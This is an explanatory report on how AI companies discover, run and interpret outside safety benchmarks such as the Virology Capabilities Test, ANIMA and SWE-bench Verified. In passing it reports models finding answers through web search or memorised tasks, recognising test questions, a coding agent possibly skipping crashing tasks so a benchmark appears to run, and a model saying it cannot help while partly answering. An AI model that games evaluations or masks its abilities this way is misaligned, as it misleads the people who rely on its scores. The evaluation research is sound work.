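SecureBio publishes a dashboard of scores on the Virology Capabilities Test and its other biology tests. The dashboard covers models from nine companies over more than three years, and SecureBio runs every test with the same settings so that the scores are comparable. A safety researcher at any of these companies can use it to compare her employer's models with rivals'. SecureBio's announcement gives no evidence that companies have changed a model or a safeguard because of the dashboard.

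An author without much funding may struggle to run a large test on every new model because of the expense. Ofir Press, a benchmark author who posts on the forum Hacker News as ofirpress, wrote that developers can be persuaded to give free access, but usually only once a benchmark is fairly popular. Authors therefore usually have to pay for access while a test is new, which is when publicity would help it most.

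Other organisations run leaderboards that combine tests by many authors. *Harder Than the Task* (2026) counted 106 benchmarks in two prominent ones, from Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI, in October 2026. It also reviewed 267 release documents published by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta since January 2023, and found 166 benchmarks that at least two of the five companies had reported. At least 60 of these shared benchmarks were therefore on neither leaderboard at the time of the count, although some may have been listed earlier. A test does not need a place on one of these leaderboards to spread.

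Leaderboards might help companies find tests, but we can't tell whether companies follow the leaderboards or the leaderboards' operators pick tests that companies already report. To find out, someone would have to compare the date each test joined a leaderboard with the date a developer first reported it.

### Rivals' reports

A developer's staff have good reason to read what competitors publish, and they can learn from a release report which tests a rival thought worth running. When Chu and colleagues asked in an open survey question what else affects a benchmark's visibility, four of the 42 respondents mentioned blog posts from major AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

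Tests move between companies. Wei made MGSM, a set of maths problems in several languages, while he worked at Google, and OpenAI and Anthropic later used it. Safety tests show a similar pattern. Among the recent releases covered by *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, every release that reported on social bias used BBQ, either alone or with one other bias measure.

Companies may be copying each other, or they may have few good tests of bias to choose from. A company might also pick BBQ so that it can compare its score with those its rivals publish, even if its staff had known about the test for years. In that case, the rivals' reports affected the choice mainly by making the test more useful, rather than easier to find.

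Developers can find an evaluation by reading another developer's report of it. Evaluation authors can't do much to start this process, because the first developer to adopt and report the test has to find it some other way.

### Contacts and funders

Wei's advice to win over managers is easier to follow from inside a company, because an outside author would first have to meet someone who works there. Wei worked on MGSM with Dipanjan Das, a colleague from another team at Google, and the test became fairly popular in Das's team.

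A funder can introduce an evaluation's author to AI companies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, supported the Virology Capabilities Test through its work with the AI Safety Fund, according to the forum's *Latest from the FMF*. The test has 322 questions about practical problems in virus research, some with original photographs and microscope images. The forum announced that the dataset was available to companies' safety teams, regulators and academics. An author funded this way has a direct route to the people who choose safety tests at several large developers.

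The forum's support may have helped the virology test become common, but so may the test's quality, which Ho and Berg rated highly, and companies' pressing need for a measure of hands-on laboratory knowledge. The forum also supported a set of about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats by the company Nemesys Insights. The set was still waiting for a security review when the forum described it. If developers adopt it as widely as the virology test, that would suggest the forum's support makes a real difference.

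Contacts are probably the most effective of these routes for safety tests, given that many of the outside evaluations in recent system cards came from organisations that already worked with the developer. They are also the hardest to study, since a conversation between a researcher and a friend at a company usually leaves no public record.

### Public and private questions

Making a test easy to find also makes contamination more likely. Wei points out that examples from a good test get copied into papers, Reddit threads and other web pages, which developers may collect as training data. Taking down the original dataset doesn't remove those copies.

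Models that can search the web may also find the answers while taking the test. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes several degrees of this problem. In a mild case, the search results contain the benchmark's name or a question's number, which steers the model towards pages about the test rather than its subject. In the worst case, the model opens a page with both the question and the correct answer and only has to copy the answer. This can happen even if the model finished training before the test existed. A public dataset page that helps engineers find a test can also give a model the answers.

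An author can accept these risks and publish everything. Staff at any company can then try the test right away without asking permission, and outsiders can check it for mistakes. Some authors reduce the risks by replacing the questions regularly. LiveCodeBench, for example, keeps collecting new problems from programming contests. Baack and colleagues note that such tests are harder to build, and that someone has to rerun older models before their scores can be compared with new ones. Regular replacement is also harder when the questions take experts weeks to write.

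A compromise is to publish some of the questions and keep the rest private. Wei credits the idea to Chris Manning, a language researcher at Stanford, who suggested checking whether any model does much better on the public questions than on the private ones. Suppose 80 of GridBreak's 120 tasks are public and 40 are private. If a model solves 48 of the public tasks (60%) and 14 of the private ones (35%), the gap is unlikely to be chance, and there is reason to suspect contamination. If it instead solves 20 of the private tasks (50%), the gap of ten percentage points could easily be chance. The method works best for large tests, and many safety tests are small. It also requires the two sets to be equally hard.

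Splitting a test into public and private tasks makes adoption a little more complicated. A company can try the public tasks on its own, but it has to involve the authors to get a score on the private ones. The authors may welcome this because they learn who is using their test.

Authors often restrict all or nearly all of the questions in tests on weapons, and an engineer who only wants to try such a test for an afternoon may not bother to apply for access. Developers will still adopt a restricted test if they want it enough, as they did with the virology test. SecureBio also keeps that test visible through the dashboard, which displays every model's score without revealing the questions. An author who can't publish a dataset can still publish a paper, a few harmless examples, a list of results and the name of a person to contact.

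When outsiders test a model over the internet, their private questions normally pass through the developer's servers, and the testers have to trust the developer not to keep them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a trial in which AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, tested Google's Gemini using special hardware and encryption that hid the questions from Google and the model's internal workings from AVERI. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. It gave Google a confidential report, and neither side published a safety score, so other developers have no result from the test to compare with their own.

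## What it takes to run an outside evaluation

An engineer who has found a promising test still has to get a score her colleagues will trust, which can take anything from a single command to weeks of work. BIG-Bench is a well-known early example of a test that took too much work to run. It contains 204 evaluations by more than 450 authors, on topics from science to social reasoning.

Wei, who admired BIG-Bench, believes it didn't become widely used because it was so hard to run. In some of its tests, the model had to write out an answer, while in others the software had to read the probability the model gave each possible answer, which required a different set-up. It also had too many parts, some with too many questions, so a full run took a long time.

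Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) reports that the company's staff had to do a lot of engineering work just to install BIG-Bench, a set of 204 evaluations. They couldn't run all of them in a reasonable time without rewriting the code to suit Anthropic's own systems. They also found bugs, including one in a variant of the social-bias test BBQ. They dropped BIG-Bench after this one attempt.

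A smaller version, BIG-Bench Hard, did much better. Wei, who made it, kept 23 of the tasks, and he reports that the makers of Claude, Gemini and Llama have all used it. He doesn't think its tasks were especially meaningful (they included recommending films and closing brackets correctly), so its success is decent evidence that companies use a test more when it takes less work. But it was also harder. According to Inspect Evals' *BBH*, it consists of tasks on which earlier models hadn't beaten the average human rater, so companies may have wanted it because it left room for improvement. Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) have since introduced an even harder successor, *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*.

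### From a download to a score

Suppose an engineer downloads GridBreak, the imaginary hacking test. She first installs its code and the software it depends on. If the authors didn't record which versions they used, she will get the newest ones, which may no longer have the functions GridBreak needs. The code may also look for a file in a folder that exists only on an author's computer. Chu and colleagues found that these were the most common faults in the code for safety benchmarks.

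OpenAI caused many such failures when it changed the commands in its Python library, which programs use to send requests to its models. Of the 27 repositories that Chu and colleagues examined, 21 used this library. Four of those used the old commands without specifying a version of the library, and two mixed old and new commands, so they couldn't run on any single version. One of the study's two testers rewrote the commands by following OpenAI's guide, and the other added code to make the old commands work. Both got the tests running, but a reader of the resulting scores wouldn't know that the testers had changed anything.

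The engineer also needs the test questions, which may be stored separately and require the authors' permission to access. Authors sometimes change the questions after publishing the code. Inspect Evals' *ANIMA*, a page about a test of how models reason about animal welfare, records that the code used to download the newest version of the questions, so two companies running the same command could get different ones. In January 2026, the maintainers changed the code to always download the same version.

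Next, she has to connect the model. Most public tests send questions to models through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. Her company's unreleased model may run on internal servers that expect requests in a different form, so she may have to write an adapter. Mistakes at this stage can make a model look worse than it is. In 2023 Anthropic trained its Claude models to expect conversations in a particular format, but the Stanford project HELM prompted every company's models the same way, so it didn't use that format. Anthropic thought the results gave a misleading impression of Claude.

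Epoch AI found many other connection problems when it tested open models through different hosting companies. Some hosts cut answers short or returned nothing, and others rejected requests because too many had arrived at once. Epoch AI retried each failed question up to three times and marked it wrong if it still failed, so a host's faults lowered the model's score. A developer that tests its own model can avoid outside hosts, but it still has to check that its servers allow long enough answers.

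Early evaluations often treated models like chatbots, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). Testing an agent requires a sandbox as well as a list of questions. A sandbox is an isolated environment where the agent can run commands without affecting real systems. GridBreak's sandbox would have to simulate a network of computers and reset it before each attempt. A missing program may cause the model to fail a task it could otherwise solve, and poor isolation may let it find the answers or reach a real network. Even large companies struggle with sandboxes. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 tasks in the programming test SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure problems.

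GridBreak would be fairly easy to grade, since software can check whether the model retrieved a secret code from the target computer. Written answers are harder to grade, because a program that looks for a letter at the end of a reply may miss a correct answer in an unexpected format. Many tests instead use a second model as a judge, and the choice of judge can change the score considerably.

Anthropic had trouble with grading when it adopted BBQ. Its staff couldn't find a working public version, so one of the company's best engineers spent an uninterrupted week writing and testing one. Much of the difficulty came from BBQ's bias score, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no bias. Some of Anthropic's models scored 0, which the staff took for progress until they discovered that the models weren't answering the questions.

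Reading the transcripts is the best way to catch such mistakes. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes how the maintainers of Inspect Evals did this. They checked that an advanced model or a human could complete the tasks, and looked for broken tools and models that got credit by cheating. METR (2024) recommends doing some basic elicitation first, then sorting the remaining failures by whether a little more work would fix them.

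For example, the engineer's model solves nine of GridBreak's 120 tasks. She reads the other 111 transcripts and finds that in 30 of them, the model tried to scan the network with a program that nobody had installed. Before she can conclude that the model is bad at hacking, she has to install the program and rerun those 30 tasks.

### How often published code works

Chu and colleagues tried to run the code for all 31 safety benchmarks in their study, which were released between November 2022 and November 2024. Two doctoral researchers, one junior and one senior, worked separately through each repository and tried to run its example scripts. They gave up on a repository if it still didn't run after four hours. When the two got different results, the study used the better one. The work took more than 220 person-hours.

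Of the 31 papers, only 12 (39%) had benchmarks that ran without modification, and only five (16%) had flawless installation instructions. The abstract wrongly describes these percentages as shares of repositories. Seven of the papers had no code to run, because they had no public repository or had published only data and other materials. Judging from the study's percentages, half of the other 24 worked as published, nine worked after changes and three never worked.

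When the code ran, debugging and running it took about two hours on average. Two hours of work would hardly deter a company that wanted the test, but it might deter an engineer who was only curious. A company would probably need more time than that, because the researchers only had to run example scripts. They didn't have to connect an unreleased model, reproduce the published scores or make the test work with a company's own harness.

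Papers with runnable code had significantly more citations per day than papers with no accessible code (p = 0.004). The difference was also significant for papers whose code ran without changes (p = 0.005), but not for papers whose code needed changes. These results don't establish that researchers prefer tests that work immediately, because the study found no significant difference when it compared those last two groups directly. With only 12 papers in one group and nine in the other, it could have missed a real difference.

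The result also doesn't show that working code leads people, let alone companies, to use a test. Authors who publish working code may be more careful and so write better tests. Users of popular tests also report bugs, which gives authors a reason to fix the code.

Coding agents can now do much of this repair work, so two hours is probably too high an estimate today. It is less clear how well they can handle a whole evaluation. *2026 May "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) describes a preprint in which coding models tried to automate the evaluation of agents, and only 30% of their attempts ran successfully. That is a harder job than repairing existing code, and newer models may do better. Someone also has to check the repairs, because an agent could get GridBreak running by skipping the tasks that crash, which would change what the score measures.

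### What Inspect standardises

The UK AI Security Institute released Inspect in May 2024 so that each team wouldn't have to build all of this itself. The user supplies the dataset, solver and scorer, and Inspect connects the model, runs agents in sandboxes, repeats questions and records transcripts. To test a different model, the user only has to change the model name in the command. Allaire says that agent tests used to be slow and complicated to set up, and that users can now run several of them, including SWE-bench and the hacking test Cybench, with a single command.

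UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* names several organisations that use Inspect. Apollo Research switched to it from its own software after a three-month trial, because Inspect had features that would have taken Apollo months to build. METR built its platform for running evaluations on top of Inspect, and other governments' institutions have adopted it too. All of these organisations test other people's models. In 2024, Allaire listed leading AI companies among the contributors to Inspect's code, so some of their staff probably use it, but we can't infer from this which tests they run.

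Developers may need Inspect less than outside testers do, since they already have their own systems for running models and storing results. If a company's harness isn't compatible with Inspect, its engineers still have to convert the test.

Someone also has to convert older tests to Inspect. Abbas and colleagues organised five-week programmes for volunteers to do this. Each volunteer wrote a plan, converted a test and had another volunteer check it. The volunteers then ran advanced models on part of the test and investigated any result that differed from the published one by more than 5%. Such differences were fairly common, because the original authors often hadn't published all their settings, such as the temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary.

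To save money, the volunteers often ran only 10–20% of the questions, or as many as they could for $100. This makes the 5% rule hard to apply. Suppose a model's true score is 50% and a volunteer tests it on 100 random questions. Even if the conversion is perfect, the result will be off by more than five percentage points about 27% of the time. A small sample can also miss a rare fault in the converted test, which would then affect everyone who runs it.

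### AnimalHarmBench

The history of AnimalHarmBench shows how much easier a test can become to run. Version 1.0, released in 2025, had more than 3,000 questions about animals. Language models judged whether each answer increased or decreased the risk of harm to animals. This version was slow to run, and a model could score well by refusing to answer or deferring to existing laws.

Sentient Futures and Compassion Aligned Machine Learning developed version 2.0, which had only 26 questions, such as whether bivalves have feelings, and was available through Inspect. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) explains the scoring. A judge model marks each answer as a pass or fail on whichever of 13 criteria are relevant, including whether the answer acknowledges uncertainty and whether it suggests practical ways to reduce harm. The score is the average of these marks, so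 a refusal scores poorly.

The test has kept changing. It now has 115 questions, and most of the added ones are in languages other than English. In February 2026, the maintainers reduced the default number of repeats from ten to five. In March, they replaced five questions that models seemed likely to recognize as part of a test. In May, they renamed the test ANIMA (Animal Norms In Moral Assessment), because another group had started using the abbreviation AHB for an unrelated benchmark.

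Users can install ANIMA with one command and run it with another, but its history is harder to follow. Sentient Futures introduced version 2.0 as an update of the original, while Inspect Evals describes ANIMA and the 2025 benchmark as separate tests by different teams, with different questions and scoring. An engineer who finds an old AnimalHarmBench score therefore has to work out which test it came from.

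No AI developer appears to have reported a score on any version of the test, though companies may have run one privately. Brazilek and Tidmarsh used it to measure whether extra training documents made a small open model more compassionate. Faunalytics' *CompassionBench* introduces a public leaderboard of how models reason about animal welfare, meant to put pressure on AI companies. Companies can choose from several competing tests. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) lists ANIMA among several animal-welfare benchmarks and notes that all of them score what a model writes, not what it does with tools.

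If developers really haven't adopted ANIMA, the reason is probably not that it's hard to use. They may not know about it, or they may not consider animal welfare a priority.

### What 26 questions can show

Cutting the test to 26 questions made it faster but less precise. On version 2.0, GPT-4.1 scored 0.72 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.65. The gap of 0.07 might reflect a real difference between the models, or it might be due to chance in which questions were used.

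*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a test's questions as a random sample of all the questions its writers could have asked. The standard error measures how much a score would typically vary between samples. For a test with n questions, each scored from 0 to 1, and an average score of p, the standard error is at most about √(p(1 − p)/n). If the average score is 0.70, the standard error is at most about 0.09 for 26 questions and 0.015 for 1,000.

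The gap between two models' scores is more uncertain than either score, because both contain error. If we treat the scores as independent, the standard error of the gap is at most about 0.13 with 26 questions, so a gap of 0.07 could easily be chance. With 1,000 questions, it is at most about 0.02, and the same gap would be convincing. The true errors are probably smaller, because version 2.0 gives partial credit. But even if the scores on individual questions varied only about half as much as the formula allows, the standard error with 26 questions would be around 0.07, as large as the gap.

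Asking each question several times helps only up to a point. Brazilek and Tidmarsh asked their 26 questions 30 times each and report a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, or 0.003. A figure that small must describe how much the average would change if they asked the same 26 questions again, not how much it would change with 26 different ones. Thirty repeats are enough to show that a gap of 0.07 is real on these particular questions, but a company that wants to know which model reasons better about animals in general needs more questions.

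A paired comparison also helps. Both models answer the same questions, so the engineer can subtract one model's score from the other's on each question and average the differences. A question that is hard for both models lowers both scores, and the subtraction removes most of that effect.

Miller gives a formula for the smallest gap that a paired comparison is likely to detect. The table applies it to tests of three sizes, using a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. It assumes that answers are either right or wrong, that each model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, and that the two models' chances have a correlation of 0.5. The smallest detectable gap is 2.8 × √((1/12 + 1/(3K))/n), where n is the number of questions and K is the number of times each model answers each one.

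| Number of questions | One answer per question | Five answers per question | Unlimited answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 0.355 | 0.213 | 0.159 |
| 115 | 0.169 | 0.101 | 0.075 |
| 1,000 | 0.057 | 0.034 | 0.026 |

Under these assumptions, a 26-question test could not reliably detect a gap of 0.07, however many times each question was repeated. A 1,000-question test could do it with one answer per question. Adding new questions helps more than repeating old ones. With 130 answers from each model, asking 26 questions five times can detect a gap as small as 0.213, while asking 130 different questions once can detect a gap as small as 0.159, though it requires writing 104 more questions.

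Miller uses a similar example to recommend at least 1,000 questions, the same number Wei suggests. He calculates that a test needs 969 questions to detect a gap of 0.03 if the models' answers don't vary. He mistakenly uses 1/9 where his assumptions give 1/12, so the correct figure is about 730. But if the answers vary as the table assumes and each model answers each question only once, the test needs about 3,600 questions.

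Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, examined these effects on real tests and found that repeats often help more than Miller's example suggests. On HumanEval, for instance, which has 164 programming problems, two models typically have to differ by 11 percentage points for the gap to be statistically significant without pairing or repeats. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing with repeats reduces it to between 2 and 4. If a 26-question test behaved the same way, the threshold with both would be about 5 to 10 points, and a gap of 0.07 (7 points) would be borderline.

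A company can easily do a paired comparison between two of its own models, but usually not between its model and a rival's, because rivals tend to publish only average scores. A small test is therefore more useful for tracking a company's own progress than for checking whether it is ahead of a competitor.

The extra questions in ANIMA may also add less precision than the same number of unrelated questions would. If some of them are translations of the same scenario, a model that does badly on one will probably do badly on the others. Miller found this problem in MGSM, which has 250 maths problems in each of ten languages. Treating all 2,500 questions as unrelated gave a standard error of 0.86 percentage points, but the correct figure was 1.62. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that standard errors from typical evaluation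 software are 40–60% too small.

A small test can still detect large changes. If one model solves nine of GridBreak's 120 tasks and the next solves 37, the difference is almost five standard errors. A safety team may only need to detect changes that large, and experts may not have time to write 1,000 realistic hacking tasks.

### When scores aren't comparable

Two companies can easily run the same test and still get scores that can't be compared, though for simple tests the problem is often minor. Epoch AI found that four popular software packages run GPQA Diamond with different instructions and settings. When it varied the instructions and temperature on one model, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%, but with only 198 questions the differences weren't statistically significant. The scores that developers reported also matched independent results.

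The choice of harness affects scores much more for agents, because it also determines which tools a model has. Epoch AI reports that changing the harness on SWE-bench Verified can change scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

Companies have also run SWE-bench Verified differently from one release to the next, according to *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong whose author also wrote OpenAI's critique of the benchmark. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 tasks and gave it a planning tool. For Claude 4, it used all 500 tasks, removed the planning tool and turned off extended reasoning. It turned reasoning back on for Claude Opus 4.6 and averaged 25 trials. OpenAI used 477 tasks and averaged four trials for o3-mini, while Google averaged ten trials for Gemini 3 and seems to have used every task.

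Averaging 25 trials instead of four makes a score more precise but doesn't systematically raise or lower it, while leaving out tasks can. If a model solves 334 of 477 tasks, its score is 70.0%. On all 500, it could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%, depending on how the model would have done on the missing 23. Changing the tools or turning on reasoning can have a larger effect.

A safety test can give a false sense of security if the company's setup is poor. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* compares results on part of RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills. One version of Claude Sonnet scored 0.21 with Anthropic's setup, but METR had got 0.51 from the same model. The next version scored 0.24 with Anthropic's setup. Comparing that score with METR's earlier result would suggest that the newer model was much worse, although Anthropic's own results suggest it was slightly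 better.

Companies therefore have a reason to adapt an outside test to their own tools, even though this makes scores harder to compare. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* suggests that an independent organisation should run each test twice, once with a standard harness and once with the company's own, and publish both scores. It proposes that companies agree on shared methods for public benchmarks until such organisations exist. Using Inspect would help, but the companies would still have to agree on which tools a model gets, how long it can reason and how many attempts count.

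## How authors help companies run tests and interpret results

The people who wrote a test can help companies with these problems. Suppose the company that adopted GridBreak, the imaginary hacking test, asks its authors for help. They could convert GridBreak to the company's harness, or ask for access to the model and run the test themselves. If they read the transcripts, they would probably spot the missing network scanner quickly, because they have seen other models fail in the same way. They could pay professional hackers to attempt the tasks, so that the company's advisory group would know whether solving 37 of 120 is a beginner's score or a professional's. They could warn that GridBreak has no defenders who notice an attack, so a model that does well on it might still fail against a real power company. Once models solved nearly every task, the authors could write harder ones.

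Few authors do all of this. SecureBio, the biosecurity nonprofit that led work on the Virology Capabilities Test, comes close.

### Adapting and running a test

A small change to the harness can greatly change a model's score. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did surprisingly badly on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules a model has to work out as it plays. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the problem to the official harness. Scores tripled when OpenAI staff used a harness that let the model keep its earlier reasoning and condense long conversations. ARC Prize, which publishes the benchmark's results, later tested GPT-6 Astra with both kinds of harness. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one adapted to the developer's software.

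A company may decide that its score is wrong and ignore the test if authors won't adapt their harness. Authors who adapt it for one company have to decide whether to do the same for its rivals.

Authors can spare a company most of this work by running the test themselves. SecureBio does this with some of its private tests, which companies can't use without its help. Under its published principles for assessing models, SecureBio gives developers overall scores but not the solutions, so that nobody can tune a model to particular questions.

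Outside testers also need help from developers. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave it a guide to setting up Codex, the company's coding agent. OpenAI also advised SecureBio on how to get the best performance from the same model. SecureBio kept control of its methods, according to its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

### From a grant to a licence

SecureBio developed the Virology Capabilities Test with a grant that came through the Frontier Model Forum. Its paper *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how it created the questions. SecureBio recruited virologists with at least one year of graduate-level research experience (the average was almost six), many of them at the American Society for Virology's annual meeting. The 68 contributors submitted more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work, typically describing an experiment and asking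 what went wrong or what to do next. Other experts reviewed each question without knowing who had written it. SecureBio then removed questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web, leaving 322, of which 221 include an image.

Developers used the test before the paper came out. OpenAI reported results from an early version in its o3 report of April 16, 2025, before SecureBio had published its recommended method, so OpenAI must have learned about the test some other way, most likely through the forum or direct contact with SecureBio. Google also used an early version for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

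The forum seems to have helped distribute the test as well as fund it. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a page that tracks scores on the test, quotes a statement in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 that major AI companies share the test through the forum.

By the end of 2025, SecureBio's tests had appeared in model cards or risk frameworks from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, according to *SecureBio AI*, a review of the organisation's year (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026). This covers all of SecureBio's tests, so not all five companies necessarily used the virology test. SecureBio had also begun to license its tests to several developers. Mueller and Donoughe, who lead the organisation and its AI work, hope licensing will keep the tests in use for real decisions rather than leaving them as academic work.

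In 2025, SecureBio collected expert scores for developers, checked the quality of evaluations and assessed models before release. It also supplied training data and lists of dangerous biological topics, which several developers used to decide what to filter out of their models' training data. Mueller and Donoughe don't say which companies bought which service, or whether any declined. Still, a developer that already works with SecureBio on training data can easily ask it about a test score.

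### How expert scores give a result meaning

OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test in 2025, nearly twice the 22.1% average of expert virologists, even though SecureBio gave the experts questions from their own specialities. The model outscored 94% of the experts on the questions each had answered. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6%, which put it in the 81st percentile.

The scores are low partly because of the format. Each question lists several statements, and a model gets credit only if it picks every true one and no false ones. With five statements, there are 31 possible selections (2⁵ − 1), so a random guess has about a 3% chance of being right. If the model only had to pick the best answer, the chance would be 20%.

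OpenAI used the easier format in its o3 report. As *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* describes, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, so the newer model appeared to be no better. When SecureBio tested them in the harder format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier version may have been close to saturation. It also made comparisons with experts misleading, because the experts' score of 22.1% came from the harder format. o3's 59% looks almost three times as high as the experts' score, but its score in the harder format was only about twice theirs.

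OpenAI has since switched to the harder format and now uses SecureBio's baseline of expert scores to set a warning level in its risk assessment. In the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI (2026) explains that an expert at the 78th percentile scored 30.8%. It rounds this to 31% as an estimate of the 80th percentile and treats any higher score as a sign that a model may offer meaningful help with a known biological threat. Because the baseline came from only 36 virologists, the 80th percentile depends on a few people's results.

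Models now score far above the baseline. In April 2026, a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 52.0%, higher than every expert who took the test. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 54%, and Astra scored 55.78% in September. OpenAI itself ran the test on Astra, while SecureBio ran it on Sol, so the two-point difference could come from the setup. In any case, o3 had already passed the 31% level, and OpenAI can learn little from another high score about whether the risk has grown. Astra exceeded the warning level on three of four similar tests, and OpenAI is considering retiring two of those three because they may be saturated.

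Scores are also harder to interpret when models outperform the experts. The answer key reflects what a few virologists agreed on, and SecureBio found some questions on which models consistently gave answers that differed from the key. At that level, a lower score might reflect the model's mistakes or errors in the key.

Even with a perfect answer key, the test wouldn't measure how much a model helps someone in a laboratory. It covers standard methods that researchers use every day, and Mueller and Donoughe call the relationship between scores and real-world risk an open question. The Frontier Model Forum and the nonprofit Sentinel Bio have funded a more direct measurement, in which novices attempt a laboratory procedure with either an AI model or only the internet.

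SecureBio also gives developers its own judgement. Three of its scientists spent about 22 hours questioning GPT-5.5 and reached conclusions that a company couldn't have drawn from the 52.0% result. They concluded that the model would probably give novices limited help with a weapon, because it tended to withhold practical details, but that its high-level advice might help people who already had experience.

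### When a model refuses to answer

SecureBio had about a week to test GPT-5.5 before its release. OpenAI had turned off the filters that block dangerous biological questions, but the model itself could still refuse. One of the tests was World Class Bio, which has 96 questions on biology that only a handful of specialists know. SecureBio reports that the newer of two pre-release versions scored 53.2% and refused 4.9% of the questions. The earlier GPT-5.4 refused about 16% and scored 57.2% on the rest.

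If refusals count as wrong answers, GPT-5.4 scores about 48% (0.84 × 57.2%), and the newer model, at 53.2%, seems to know more biology. Leaving out refused questions raises the newer model's score to about 56% (53.2% ÷ 0.951), slightly below GPT-5.4's 57.2%, so the apparent improvement came from the newer model's greater willingness to answer.

Leaving out refusals can also mislead, because the refused questions may be the ones the model was least or most likely to get right. OpenAI instead counts every refusal as a correct answer, which gives an upper limit on what the model could have scored. The table shows four results scored by all three methods, assuming that refusals earned no credit in the raw scores.

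| Model and test | Refusals count as wrong | Refusals left out | Refusals count as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, World Class Bio | 48% | 57% | 64% |
| GPT-5.5 (pre-release), World Class Bio | 53% | 56% | 58% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Virology Capabilities Test | 56% | 60% | 63% |
| GPT-6 Astra, tacit knowledge test | 63% | 86% | 90% |

The choice matters most for the last test, a set of 60 questions that OpenAI wrote with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. Astra got 38 right and refused or partly avoided another 16. Its raw score of 63% is below OpenAI's warning level of 80% and would suggest that Astra fell well short of experts, but either correction puts it above them. Two companies could also both report an "adjusted" score but calculate it differently.

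Someone who knows the subject may need to read a model's refusals. On ABLE, a SecureBio test in which an agent redesigns proteins using specialised AI tools, GPT-5.5 often said it couldn't help and then did part of the task. In one case, it declined to recommend a tool for a dangerous purpose but named several correct ones for general use. Software that looks for phrases such as "I can't help" would record this as a safe response, and an engineer without training in biology might not notice that the tools named for general use also answered the original request.

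The simplest way to keep refusals from hiding a model's abilities is to test a version that hasn't learned to refuse. OpenAI gave SecureBio a version of GPT-5.6 Sol like this. In one task, the model had to design DNA that gets past the screening systems of companies that make DNA to order. The version intended for release refused outright. The unrestricted version set a new record, although SecureBio thinks its method would be inconvenient for an attacker. If SecureBio had tested only the release version, it would have learned about OpenAI's safeguards but nothing about the model's underlying ability.

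### SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI and the SWE-bench team divided the work differently. The original test of software repair was already popular when OpenAI decided to use it to track how well models could act autonomously, one of the risks in its Preparedness Framework. Its staff found that some tasks were nearly impossible for reasons unrelated to skill. In one, the repaired program had to display a warning whose exact wording was not in the instructions.

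OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how the company fixed the test. It had 93 software developers check 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. The developers had first passed a trial based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had labelled carefully. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on whether the description left out too much and on whether the grading would reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3 on either question, or if someone found another major problem.

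This removed 68.3% of the tasks. Unfair grading affected 61.1% and vague descriptions 38.3%, and many tasks had both faults. From the remaining tasks, OpenAI kept as many of the longer ones as it could and chose the rest at random to make a set of 500. It also worked with SWE-bench's authors on a new harness that runs each task in a container, a package with all the software the task needs.

GPT-4o's best score was 33.2% on the new set, compared with 16% on the original. Some of the increase could have come from removing hard tasks along with the broken ones, so OpenAI also compared scores on tasks of similar difficulty. Scores rose within each difficulty group, which suggests that the original test underestimated the models.

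SWE-bench Verified became a standard part of release announcements, but OpenAI abandoned it 18 months later. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82. The rate for the whole benchmark is probably much lower, because OpenAI chose tasks that models often failed, but those 82 tasks alone are 16.4% of the total. A model that solved every other task would score 83.6%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%.

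The other reason was contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about the tasks, and all three could reproduce parts of some original descriptions or solutions. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one solution after seeing only the task's ID. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in at least one it appeared to have memorized details of the later software release. A model could therefore score higher because it had seen more of the answers.

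OpenAI recommended that developers use SWE-bench Pro, a harder test by different authors. The company later checked that test as well and estimated that about 30% of its 731 public tasks were broken. It withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

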